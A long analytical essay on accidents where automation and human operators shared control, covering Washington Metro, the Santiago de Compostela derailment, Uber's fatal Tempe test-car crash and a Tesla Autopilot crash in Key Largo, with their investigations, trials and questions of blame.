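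The NTSB made 20 recommendations in a letter to Metro. It asked Metro to ensure trains could not default to a higher speed when safety required a lower one, to match the cars' braking to the track layout, and to keep operators in practice at manual driving. It also wanted controllers to be able to intervene at the first sign of an automation failure and to have clear guidelines on when to stop a train.

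Metro had already made several changes:

- In January 1996 it installed new anti-slide software. In two later tests on wetted rails, a train running automatically at just over 70 mph stopped at or before its marker.
- On 2 February it limited trains to 49 mph in bad weather. If a train received a higher limit, controllers now had to order the operator to stop and drive manually to the next station. The same order repeated rule 3.1.
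- On 14 February it put the ban on parking spare trains on the arrival track in writing.

The February speed order addressed what had happened to T-111, since a controller no longer had to decide whether 75 mph in the snow was an emergency.

### Fort Totten, and the return of automatic operation

On 22 June 2009 a Red Line train in automatic operation struck a stationary train near Fort Totten station in Washington. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 to hospital, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* quotes the finding that the control system was still sending the moving train a 55 mph speed command when it hit. The operator had applied the emergency brake too late to prevent the collision.

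Metro then suspended automatic operation on every line. Investigators later found that automatic operation had not caused the crash, according to Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025). The fault was in train detection, which the speed limits for manually driven trains also depended on. Switching to manual driving therefore did not fix the fault, though an operator who saw a train ahead could brake sooner.

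The suspension lasted 15 years. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025), which oversees the system, has allowed automatic operation on the Red Line since 9 December 2024. Metro resumed it on the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025 and on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 15 June, again allowing speeds of up to 75 mph.

Overruns also returned. The GW Hatchet (2025) reported about 220 on the Red Line between December 2024 and April 2025, compared with 144 on the entire system in 2023. This time, the overruns led the commission to refuse in April to let Metro extend automatic operation to other lines, though it approved the extension in May, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). Metro said in June that no train in automatic operation had passed a red signal since the restart.

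WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time* reports that operators now drive manually in bad weather, during track work and when trains in both directions share one track. They would therefore not have to argue for manual control in a snowstorm like the one in 1996.

At other times, operators apparently still need permission to change mode. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2026) lists as an improper train movement a case from 28 March 2025 in which an operator near Union Station switched to manual "without permission" and drove on without speed commands. That operator kept the train moving, so the case does not show how Metro would treat an operator who stopped because continuing seemed unsafe.

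## Santiago de Compostela 2013: where automatic speed supervision ended

On the evening of 24 July 2013, an express train from Madrid to Ferrol derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela, in north-west Spain, at more than twice the speed limit, killing eighty people. Unlike the train at Shady Grove, this one was under manual control throughout, and the driver could have braked at any time. It was unclear whether the railway had equipment to enforce the limit on that curve or relied on the driver to remember it.

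### Continuous supervision and checks at signals

The line from Ourense to Santiago opened in December 2011 with two kinds of automatic train protection. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed continuously. Balises, small transmitters between the rails, send the train the speed limits ahead, and the onboard equipment brakes if the train exceeds them. ASFA, Spain's conventional system, also uses balises, but they carry much less information. An expert told an inquiry by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that ASFA warns the driver where to brake and checks the train only near signals.

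Adif, the state company that manages the track, had rules for placing ASFA balises at signals, level crossings and temporary speed limits, such as those set during track work. The rules did not require balises at permanent limits, such as the 80 km/h limit on this curve.

### Why the train was running on ASFA

Most details of the accident come from the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014). The train, a Class 730 run by the state operator Renfe, carried both ETCS and ASFA. Soon after Class 730 trains began using the line, their ETCS equipment proved unreliable. According to Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial*, the equipment ran out of memory and failed to read some balises, which made trains stop for no reason. Renfe asked Adif to let the trains run on ASFA and lineside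 signals instead. Adif first approved this in June 2012 for one month, but ETCS was still off when the train crashed 13 months later.

The track also lacked ETCS at the curve. Coverage towards Santiago ended at kilometre 80.069, more than four kilometres before the curve began at kilometre 84.228. The original plan extended ETCS to Santiago station. During construction, the Ministry of Development approved a change from standard gauge to the wider Iberian gauge, so that trains could continue onto the region's other lines without adjusting their wheels. The last part of the new line then came under Santiago station's signalling, which used ASFA. Adif's rules required trains to change from ETCS to ASFA before the first caution signal for the junction ahead, which put the changeover at kilometre 80.

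A train with ETCS working would therefore also have reached the curve on ASFA. Bustos reports two expert opinions on whether ETCS would have prevented the accident. César Mariñas Dávila, a court expert, said the accident would never have happened if ETCS had been live to kilometre 88, but that is true only if the train's own ETCS had also been switched on. Two specialists from the public research centre Cédex said that disconnecting ETCS had multiplied the risk by a million and that the system would have stopped the train in time, but it is hard to see how the on-board equipment could have enforced a limit four kilometres beyond the end of the coverage. The equipment might still have helped, because Adif's rules required an announcement of the changeover, and the changeover point was 17 metres before the place where this driver normally thought about braking.

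The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission considered the shortened coverage irrelevant to the cause, since this train would have been on ASFA anyway. That is true of the train as it ran that day, but only because ETCS had been switched off. Someone could equally defend the decision to switch it off by saying that ETCS did not reach the curve. Protecting this train at the curve would have required reversing both decisions or adding protection to ASFA.

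### The last six kilometres

The driver took over at Ourense and left four minutes late. He had driven the line 59 times in both directions and knew about the 80 km/h limit. He usually started slowing at three boards that announce the caution signal, about four kilometres before the curve.

The driver's work phone rang at 20:39:06, and he answered nine seconds later, when the train was travelling at 199 km/h, according to the investigating court (Xdo. de Instrución N. 3 de Santiago de Compostela, 2018). The caller was the train manager, who checked tickets and looked after passengers. He wanted to know whether the train would fit at a more convenient platform at Pontedeume, a stop well beyond Santiago.

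| Kilometre | Distance from start of curve | Event or marker |
|---|---|---|
| 78.280 | 5.9 km before | Driver answers the phone |
| 80.069 | 4.2 km before | ETCS coverage ends |
| 80.086–80.398 | 4.1–3.8 km before | Three boards announce the caution signal |
| 80.619 | 3.6 km before | Caution signal, showing green |
| 80.803 | 3.4 km before | Board tells drivers to change ASFA mode |
| 84.176 | 52 m before | Junction signal, showing green; train passes at 195 km/h with emergency brake applied |
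| 84.228 | – | Curve begins |
| 84.273 | 45 m after | Sign marking the change of speed |
| 84.413 | 185 m after | Train derails at 179 km/h |

The driver passed the three boards about half a minute into the call. At that speed he had roughly 75 seconds before the curve, and he was on the phone for nearly all of that time. He later told the court that he never saw the boards and did not know why, and that he thought the curve was still some way off. The line has 31 tunnels and 35 viaducts, so the two tunnels and the viaduct on this approach may not have helped him much in working out where he was.

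The call ended at 20:40:55. When the driver braked, the train was at the last signal before the curve and less than five seconds from derailing. To slow to 80 km/h in the remaining 52 metres, it would have had to decelerate at more than twice the acceleration of gravity.

### Green signals and a sign inside the curve

No sign or signal beside the track warned of the lower limit in advance. Both signals were green because the line ahead was clear, and their 60 and 50 km/h limits applied only to trains taking a diverging track. ASFA did not brake trains at green signals. It allowed the train to run at up to 200 km/h, so the train was not speeding until it reached the curve.

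The only sign for the change of speed stood 45 metres into the curve. Its orange colour meant that the limit dropped there, but the number on it, 84.2, was the position on the line. A driver had to remember that the new limit was 80 km/h or look it up in the timetable or Adif's table of maximum speeds. Investigators found no rule requiring a fixed sign for a drop of this kind.

The cab had a dead man's device, a pedal that the driver had to operate in a regular sequence to show that he was still at the controls. The driver said that drivers follow the sequence without noticing. He could therefore keep operating the pedal correctly without knowing where he was.

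When the driver was asked in court whether ASFA could have made a difference, he answered that "it all depends on me having to know" when to adjust his speed. He said a physical reminder on the track might be an improvement, but conceded that the existing signals had been enough for him.

### A risk the railway had assigned to the driver

The line's safety documents confirm the driver's description. Before a railway opens, the contractors who install its signalling prepare a safety case, a set of documents in which they argue that the system is safe. The safety case for this line had a section on "exported risks", which were risks that the signalling could not deal with and somebody else had to. In it, the contractors noted that trains running on ASFA had to obey the table of maximum speeds and that ASFA did not supervise those speeds on board. They exported both risks to the driver.

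The formal division of responsibility was clear, but the timetable and the speed table obscured it. Both listed ETCS, with ASFA as a backup, as far as kilometre 85, past the start of the curve. This does not seem to have misled the driver, who told the court he was running on ASFA, but it could have misled a planner or manager checking whether the curve had automatic protection.

On 26 December 2011, about two weeks after the line opened, a lead driver at Renfe emailed his manager a report on the line. He described a fault at the changeover, where ASFA could trigger an emergency if a train had not slowed to 200 km/h early enough. He also warned of the sudden drop to 80 km/h, with no advance notice at the trackside and no ETCS, and suggested asking for permanent speed signs.

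Renfe passed the first problem to Adif, which solved it by imposing a temporary speed limit around the changeover. The investigators found no record that the second problem reached Adif. The lead driver and his manager had decided that the change of speed complied with the regulations, and gave drivers more training on it instead. At least nine people at Renfe could have known about the warning.

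More training was a weak remedy for this risk, because the driver who crashed knew the limit and where to brake for it but lost track of his position. Adif carried out eight inspections from the cab and Renfe staff accompanied 127 journeys on the route, but neither reported a defect on the approach to the curve. These checks could easily miss the risk of distraction, because a driver with an inspector beside him is unlikely to discuss platforms on the phone.

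### The inquiry and its independence

The Commission concluded that the cause was excessive speed, in breach of the timetable and the speed table. It named the phone call as a contributory cause because the call had reduced the driver's attention. The missing signs, the gap in ETCS coverage and the exported risks appear in the body of the report but not in its statement of cause.

Critics of this finding can point to who carried out the investigation. The team included the traffic safety directors of Adif and Renfe, and Adif's traffic safety directorate had certified the line's signalling as safe in December 2011. Ineco, a state-owned engineering company, had written the independent assessment of the safety case and then did support work for the chief investigator. The Commission was part of the Ministry of Development, which had authorised the line to open.

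The European Railway Agency, an EU body, published a report on the inquiry in 2016. The Commission, known in Spain as CIAF, responded that the minister had appointed its president and five members according to law, from people of recognised standing and experience in their fields (CIAF, 2016). This answers a complaint about the members' qualifications, but not one about the investigating team, which included directors from Adif and Renfe. Both organisations had an obvious interest in a finding that blamed only the driver.

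In Metropolitano's *Víctimas y abogado del maquinista coinciden*, the victims' association and the driver's lawyer both say the criminal trial showed that Adif had never analysed the risk of the curve. The lawyer calls this omission the real cause of the crash.

The Commission did not ignore the subject, since its own recommendations address most of what the critics say it missed:

- Adif should put up fixed signs wherever the speed limit drops by more than a certain amount.
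- It should install a series of ASFA balises before such places, so that trains brake in stages.
- New lines should have a risk assessment that covers the whole journey, including how the driver and the equipment work together when some of it is out of use.
- The railway authority should make sure that calls to the cab do not distract drivers.

Of these, the balises would have helped this train most, because they can brake a train even when the driver is not looking. The driver had already missed three boards and might have missed a speed sign as well. Trains returned to the track five days after the accident, limited to 30 km/h through the accident zone. That limit was still in force when the Commission reported in 2014.

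### Two convictions, then one

The criminal case took more than twelve years. On 26 July 2024 a judge convicted the driver, Francisco Garzón, and Adif's former traffic safety director, Andrés Cortabitarte. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024) reports that each received 30 months in prison and a 54-month professional ban, for 79 deaths and 143 injuries. (The Commission's figure of 80 deaths includes one that Renfe reported later.)

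The judge held that both men had unlawfully increased a risk it was their job to prevent. According to Crónica Económica, she found that the call was not urgent and that the driver had failed to take the most basic precaution before answering it. He had said he had to answer because the train might be on fire. Metropolitano's *La defensa del maquinista no comparte el fallo de la sentencia* reports that his lawyer announced an appeal, arguing that the judge should have reduced the sentence because of the long delay, the compensation paid and the driver's apology to the victims.

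On 23 January 2026 the provincial court of A Coruña upheld the driver's sentence and acquitted Cortabitarte, by two judges to one. According to Bustos, the majority found that no Spanish or EU rule in 2011 required a separate risk study of the curve, and that the norms of the time accepted that the driver carried the risk. They also found it was not certain enough that a study would have led to ETCS on the curve and prevented the accident. Finally, they wanted to judge the decisions of 2011 without hindsight.

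The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, argued that European technical standards did require a risk evaluation before the line opened, and that omitting it had put the whole burden on the driver. She noted that Cortabitarte had signed the safety certificate without checking that the line complied, and had later authorised the disconnection of ETCS.

The majority's argument about hindsight is its weakest, because Renfe's lead driver had described the danger within weeks of the opening. Its argument about causation is stronger, but depends on what a study would have had to achieve. If only ETCS all the way to Santiago would have helped, a study probably would not have produced it in time. A few ASFA balises would have been a much smaller request, but nobody can show that Adif would have installed them, and a criminal conviction requires more than a good chance that it would have. The Paris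 appeal judges in the Air France 447 case did find that the link between the companies' omissions and the deaths was certain, but on different facts and under different law.

The Spanish ruling is final because the law that allows a further appeal in such cases applies only to proceedings begun since December 2015. Renfe and its insurer, QBE, still face more than €22 million in compensation.

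## Tempe 2018: a test car that left emergency braking to its operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Uber relied on this operator to brake in an emergency, but she otherwise had nothing to do with the controls. The driver at Santiago, by contrast, was already driving the train himself when the railway relied on him to brake for a curve.

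Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software, radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. The operator could take over at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

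The usual levels of automation do not fit a test car well. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, classifies this one as Level 3, while the NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4. But Uber's rules required constant supervision, so the operator had the job of a Level 2 driver. The NTSB noted that it may not be obvious whether the computer, the human, or both are in control of such vehicles.

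### From first detection to impact

The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, outside a crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
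| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
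| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software predicts a collision and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0 | 39 | – | Impact |

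The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had been slowing before then only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its classification. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

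Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but each time her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not work out her direction, so it either predicted her path from the goal or treated her as stationary.

The NTSB describes this rule but does not give Uber's reason for it. The engineers may have been thinking of cases where a new label means the sensors have picked up a different object, which would make the old track misleading. But the software could have kept the track while the label was in doubt, and Uber changed it to do so after the crash.

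Correctly classifying the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the software did not include crossing the road outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict such a crossing only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber had recognised this hazard but relied largely on its operators to handle it. They routinely met people crossing this way, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

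Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but it shows little about how the software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a crash its engineers had already studied.

### One second without braking

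Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real.

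Uber used the delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the car might otherwise have made violent manoeuvres unnecessarily. The worry was reasonable for a car in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of them.

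After that second, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, because Uber had left such situations to the operator, who should have been braking by then.

Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. At the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast.

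The software gave no alert when the one-second delay began. The NTSB's preliminary account, which Fortune (2018) quoted, said the system was "not designed to alert the operator". The final report corrected this, stating that the system did give an alert, but 0.2 seconds before impact. During the second before the alert, the operator was responsible for braking while the software continued to steer.

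Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If the software had given a similar warning when it first predicted the collision, a three-second response would still have been too late. To warn her in time, it would have had to predict Herzberg's path sooner.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

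The XC90 came with a Volvo system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. It worked when a person drove the car, but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

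Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to react to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a real XC90 on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

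By December 2018 Uber had resolved the technical conflict with Volvo's system by changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Until then, going without Volvo's system would have been safer if Uber's own software had braked equally well in an emergency, but the NTSB found that Uber's software was worse in some respects.

### What the operator was doing

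The NTSB analysed video from a camera facing the operator. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap of the route. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

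Records from a streaming service show that the operator's account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the programme at any particular moment is indirect, but the streaming records, the direction of her gaze and the tablet data all support that conclusion.

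The operator would probably have had time to react. Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In the car's forward-facing video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the camera had. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that it could have stopped if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

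### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

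The change gave the remaining operator more work, since recording an event now required her to look away from the road. It also removed someone who might have noticed Herzberg or objected to the phone. The operator in this crash had started training for the second seat and switched to working alone in October 2017. She had since completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber's rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The inward-facing cameras could have shown whether operators complied, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore knew that some operators used phones at the wheel, and it cut the number of people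 in the car during the same period. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

### The NTSB's findings on Uber

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

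Uber's testing group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator, even after the crash.

Automation complacency means poor monitoring of a system that usually works well. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the term to the operator, who had made 73 trips, and to Uber, which had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well. The term fits the company better. The operator's show began playing a few minutes before the car reached a public road, which looks more like a decision to break a rule than a gradual loss of attention. Her earlier trips may have convinced her that this was safe.

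When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, in Pittsburgh, it used two people per car, limited speed to 25 mph and installed a camera system that chimed if the operator looked away for several seconds. It had also created a safety department. Arizona had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB's report, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing risks such as operator inattention before allowing them to test.

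### The prosecution of the operator

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

In September 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports. If she completed the probation, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

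Because the operator pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much of the responsibility lay with Uber's design and supervision. Her plea established that she had committed a crime, but not that she was more responsible than the company.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails. People misattribute responsibility to the nearest operator, who had limited control, and this, she says, protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it. Her two main examples are the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447. Elish posted a preprint of the paper in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash.

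Elish accepts that blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

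Tempe fits that description. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of the operator looking down, and coverage soon treated her as the cause. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. The criminal case later focused on her too, although Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

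The evidence of streaming seriously weakens the argument as applied to this operator. She had the power to stop the car, an unobstructed view and probably enough time, and she knew the rules banned phones. The train operator at Shady Grove needed permission to drive manually, and the first officer at Nagoya was pushing against a stabilizer he did not know had moved. The Tempe operator faced no comparable obstacle, so blaming her is not a misattribution.

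But she controlled only the trip itself. Other people at Uber had decided to suppress braking, switch off Volvo's system, remove the second operator and leave the camera footage largely unwatched. Each of these decisions was safe only if the remaining operator never looked away at the wrong moment, yet Uber had her record events on a tablet. An operator who obeyed every rule could have been looking at the tablet when Herzberg stepped into the car's lane, and would have had the same 0.2 seconds of warning. Making an entry took only one or two touches, so it would have been much less dangerous than watching a television programme, but the danger came from Uber's design rather than from misconduct.

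Elish's argument therefore describes who faced punishment better than who deserved blame. The NTSB put the operator first in its probable cause but directed most of its criticism at Uber. Contrary to what Elish's theory would predict, its report did not make the technology look faultless. But the NTSB cannot punish anyone, and the operator was the only person convicted over Herzberg's death.

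## Key Largo 2019 and Katy 2026: drivers who pressed the accelerator with the software engaged

In fatal crashes in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and Katy, Texas, in 2026, a Tesla went straight on at a T-junction. Both drivers had engaged the driver-assistance software and then pressed the accelerator. In Tempe, the operator had left the controls alone until the last moment, so it was at least clear that the software had been driving. In Key Largo, the driver set the speed while the software steered, and lawyers are still arguing over what that division of control meant. As of July 2026, investigators had not said what the software was still doing when the car in Katy left the road.

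### What the accelerator takes over

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, provides partial automation (Level 2). Its two main functions are Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car's collision warnings and automatic emergency braking work with or without Autopilot.

Pressing the brake ends the automation, and the driver then steers and controls the speed. Pressing the accelerator overrides only the cruise control's speed command. Autosteer keeps steering, and the cruise control returns to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal. A driver who finds the software too slow can therefore speed up without having to switch anything back on afterwards. The only notice of the change is a dashboard message, after six seconds, that the cruise control will not brake.

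On a 2019 Model S, control divides as follows:

| Driver's action | Steering | Speed | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pedals alone | Software | Software | Software |
| Presses the accelerator | Software | Driver (disputed: whether the software keeps any part) | Disputed: software or nobody but the driver |
| Releases the accelerator | Software | Software, back at the set speed | Software |
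| Presses the brake | Driver | Driver | Software can still step in |

The override at Nagoya was also partial, but the first officer could feel something resisting him. Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla doesn't conflict with the steering software, so the car holds its lane as before, and the driver feels nothing to suggest that the cruise control has stopped braking.

### Card Sound Road

The facts of the Florida crash come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and expert evidence a jury could hear. George McGee had owned his Model S for about three months. He drove it 100 miles from Boca Raton to the Keys two or three times a week, and had Autopilot on for more than 80% of his driving time.

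On 25 April 2019 McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with several curves and almost no lighting, where people often walk or park at the roadside. Because the road was not a highway, the cruise control had capped the car's speed at 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. "I was looking down," he later told the emergency operator. The car ran a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

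The car had displayed the message that the cruise control would not brake 66 seconds before the crash. The next alert, a visual one, came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot aborted for a reason the car did not record. At 62 mph the car covers about 150 feet in that time, so the alert was useless to a driver looking at the floor. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at that speed.

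The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or brake. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that collected data to develop future features and could not brake or steer. A log can therefore include obstacles that a car's computers had identified but the software controlling the brakes was not using. Tesla kept the two apart to avoid braking for hazards that did not exist, which was also why Uber suppressed braking in its test cars.

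### What McGee expected the car to do

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that the car would not stop at stop signs, and that reacting to them was his job. But he said he expected the car to avoid collisions. He thought that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it", and he believed that the emergency braking had malfunctioned.

These statements are compatible, since a driver can know that the car will run a stop sign and still count on it to brake for a solid object. Reading the dashboard message would not have corrected that belief about braking, because the message referred to the cruise control, not the emergency braking. His testimony needs some caution: he gave it after the crash and had an interest in sharing the blame. At the scene he told police only that he had been "using cruise control".

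The car checked McGee's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the wheel. After three warnings it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On average, he had it back on within two and a half minutes. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second.

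In the final 20 seconds, however, the check triggered no warning. According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout, because he was holding it with one hand while he felt for the phone with the other. Like the dead man's pedal at Santiago, the sensor could detect that a driver was present but not whether he was looking ahead.

### Did the override make Autopilot irrelevant?

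McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial, which left Tesla as the only defendant. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the accelerator is pressed 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether exceeding the 45 mph cap had switched off Autopilot's control of speed and the emergency braking.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had been overriding the cruise control for at least 20 seconds, or more than a third of a mile, and the company said "the car wasn't driving itself". It added that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Emergency braking at the time was designed to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but the Tahoe was off the road, side-on and in the dark. McGee had also stopped at the junction dozens of times before by pressing the brake.

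Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that Tesla's design had helped cause the crash because it let McGee use Autosteer on an unsuitable road, did too little to keep him attentive, and neither warned him nor braked. Their expert Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, thought that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have been driving without Autopilot that day or have paid more attention to keep it. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended on the day of the crash. The judge, Beth Bloom, called Tesla's objection persuasive but left it to the jury. She also pointed out that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension policy.

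The plaintiffs' experts made large concessions. Moore never said conclusively that the emergency braking should have triggered. Mary Cummings, their other main expert, accepted that it was speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign.

On this evidence, Tesla's argument about emergency braking is the stronger one. If the feature was not built to react to a vehicle parked side-on off the road, it hardly matters whether pressing the accelerator had switched it off.

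Its argument that McGee was driving is weaker because it leaves out the steering. According to the court's account of the facts, the car "continued to steer" while he pressed the pedal, as Tesla had designed it to. In an ordinary car, a driver who bends down at 62 mph risks drifting out of the lane, which is a strong reason to look up. Autosteer reduced that risk and so made a long search for a phone easier. Bloom used similar reasoning about lane departures when she allowed Moore to testify. The software could therefore have contributed to the crash without controlling the speed, though this does not prove that McGee would have looked up in time without Autosteer.

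The plaintiffs' case about the road is also strong. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. The software had capped the car's speed on Card Sound Road because it classified the road as something else, and Moore argued that Tesla could have used the same kind of information to make Autosteer unavailable there. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it to certain roads. Tesla considered the CT6 a different kind of product because it allowed hands-free driving. Industry custom is a fair defence against the charge that Tesla fell below the standards of 2019, but it does not show that a restriction would have made no difference to McGee.

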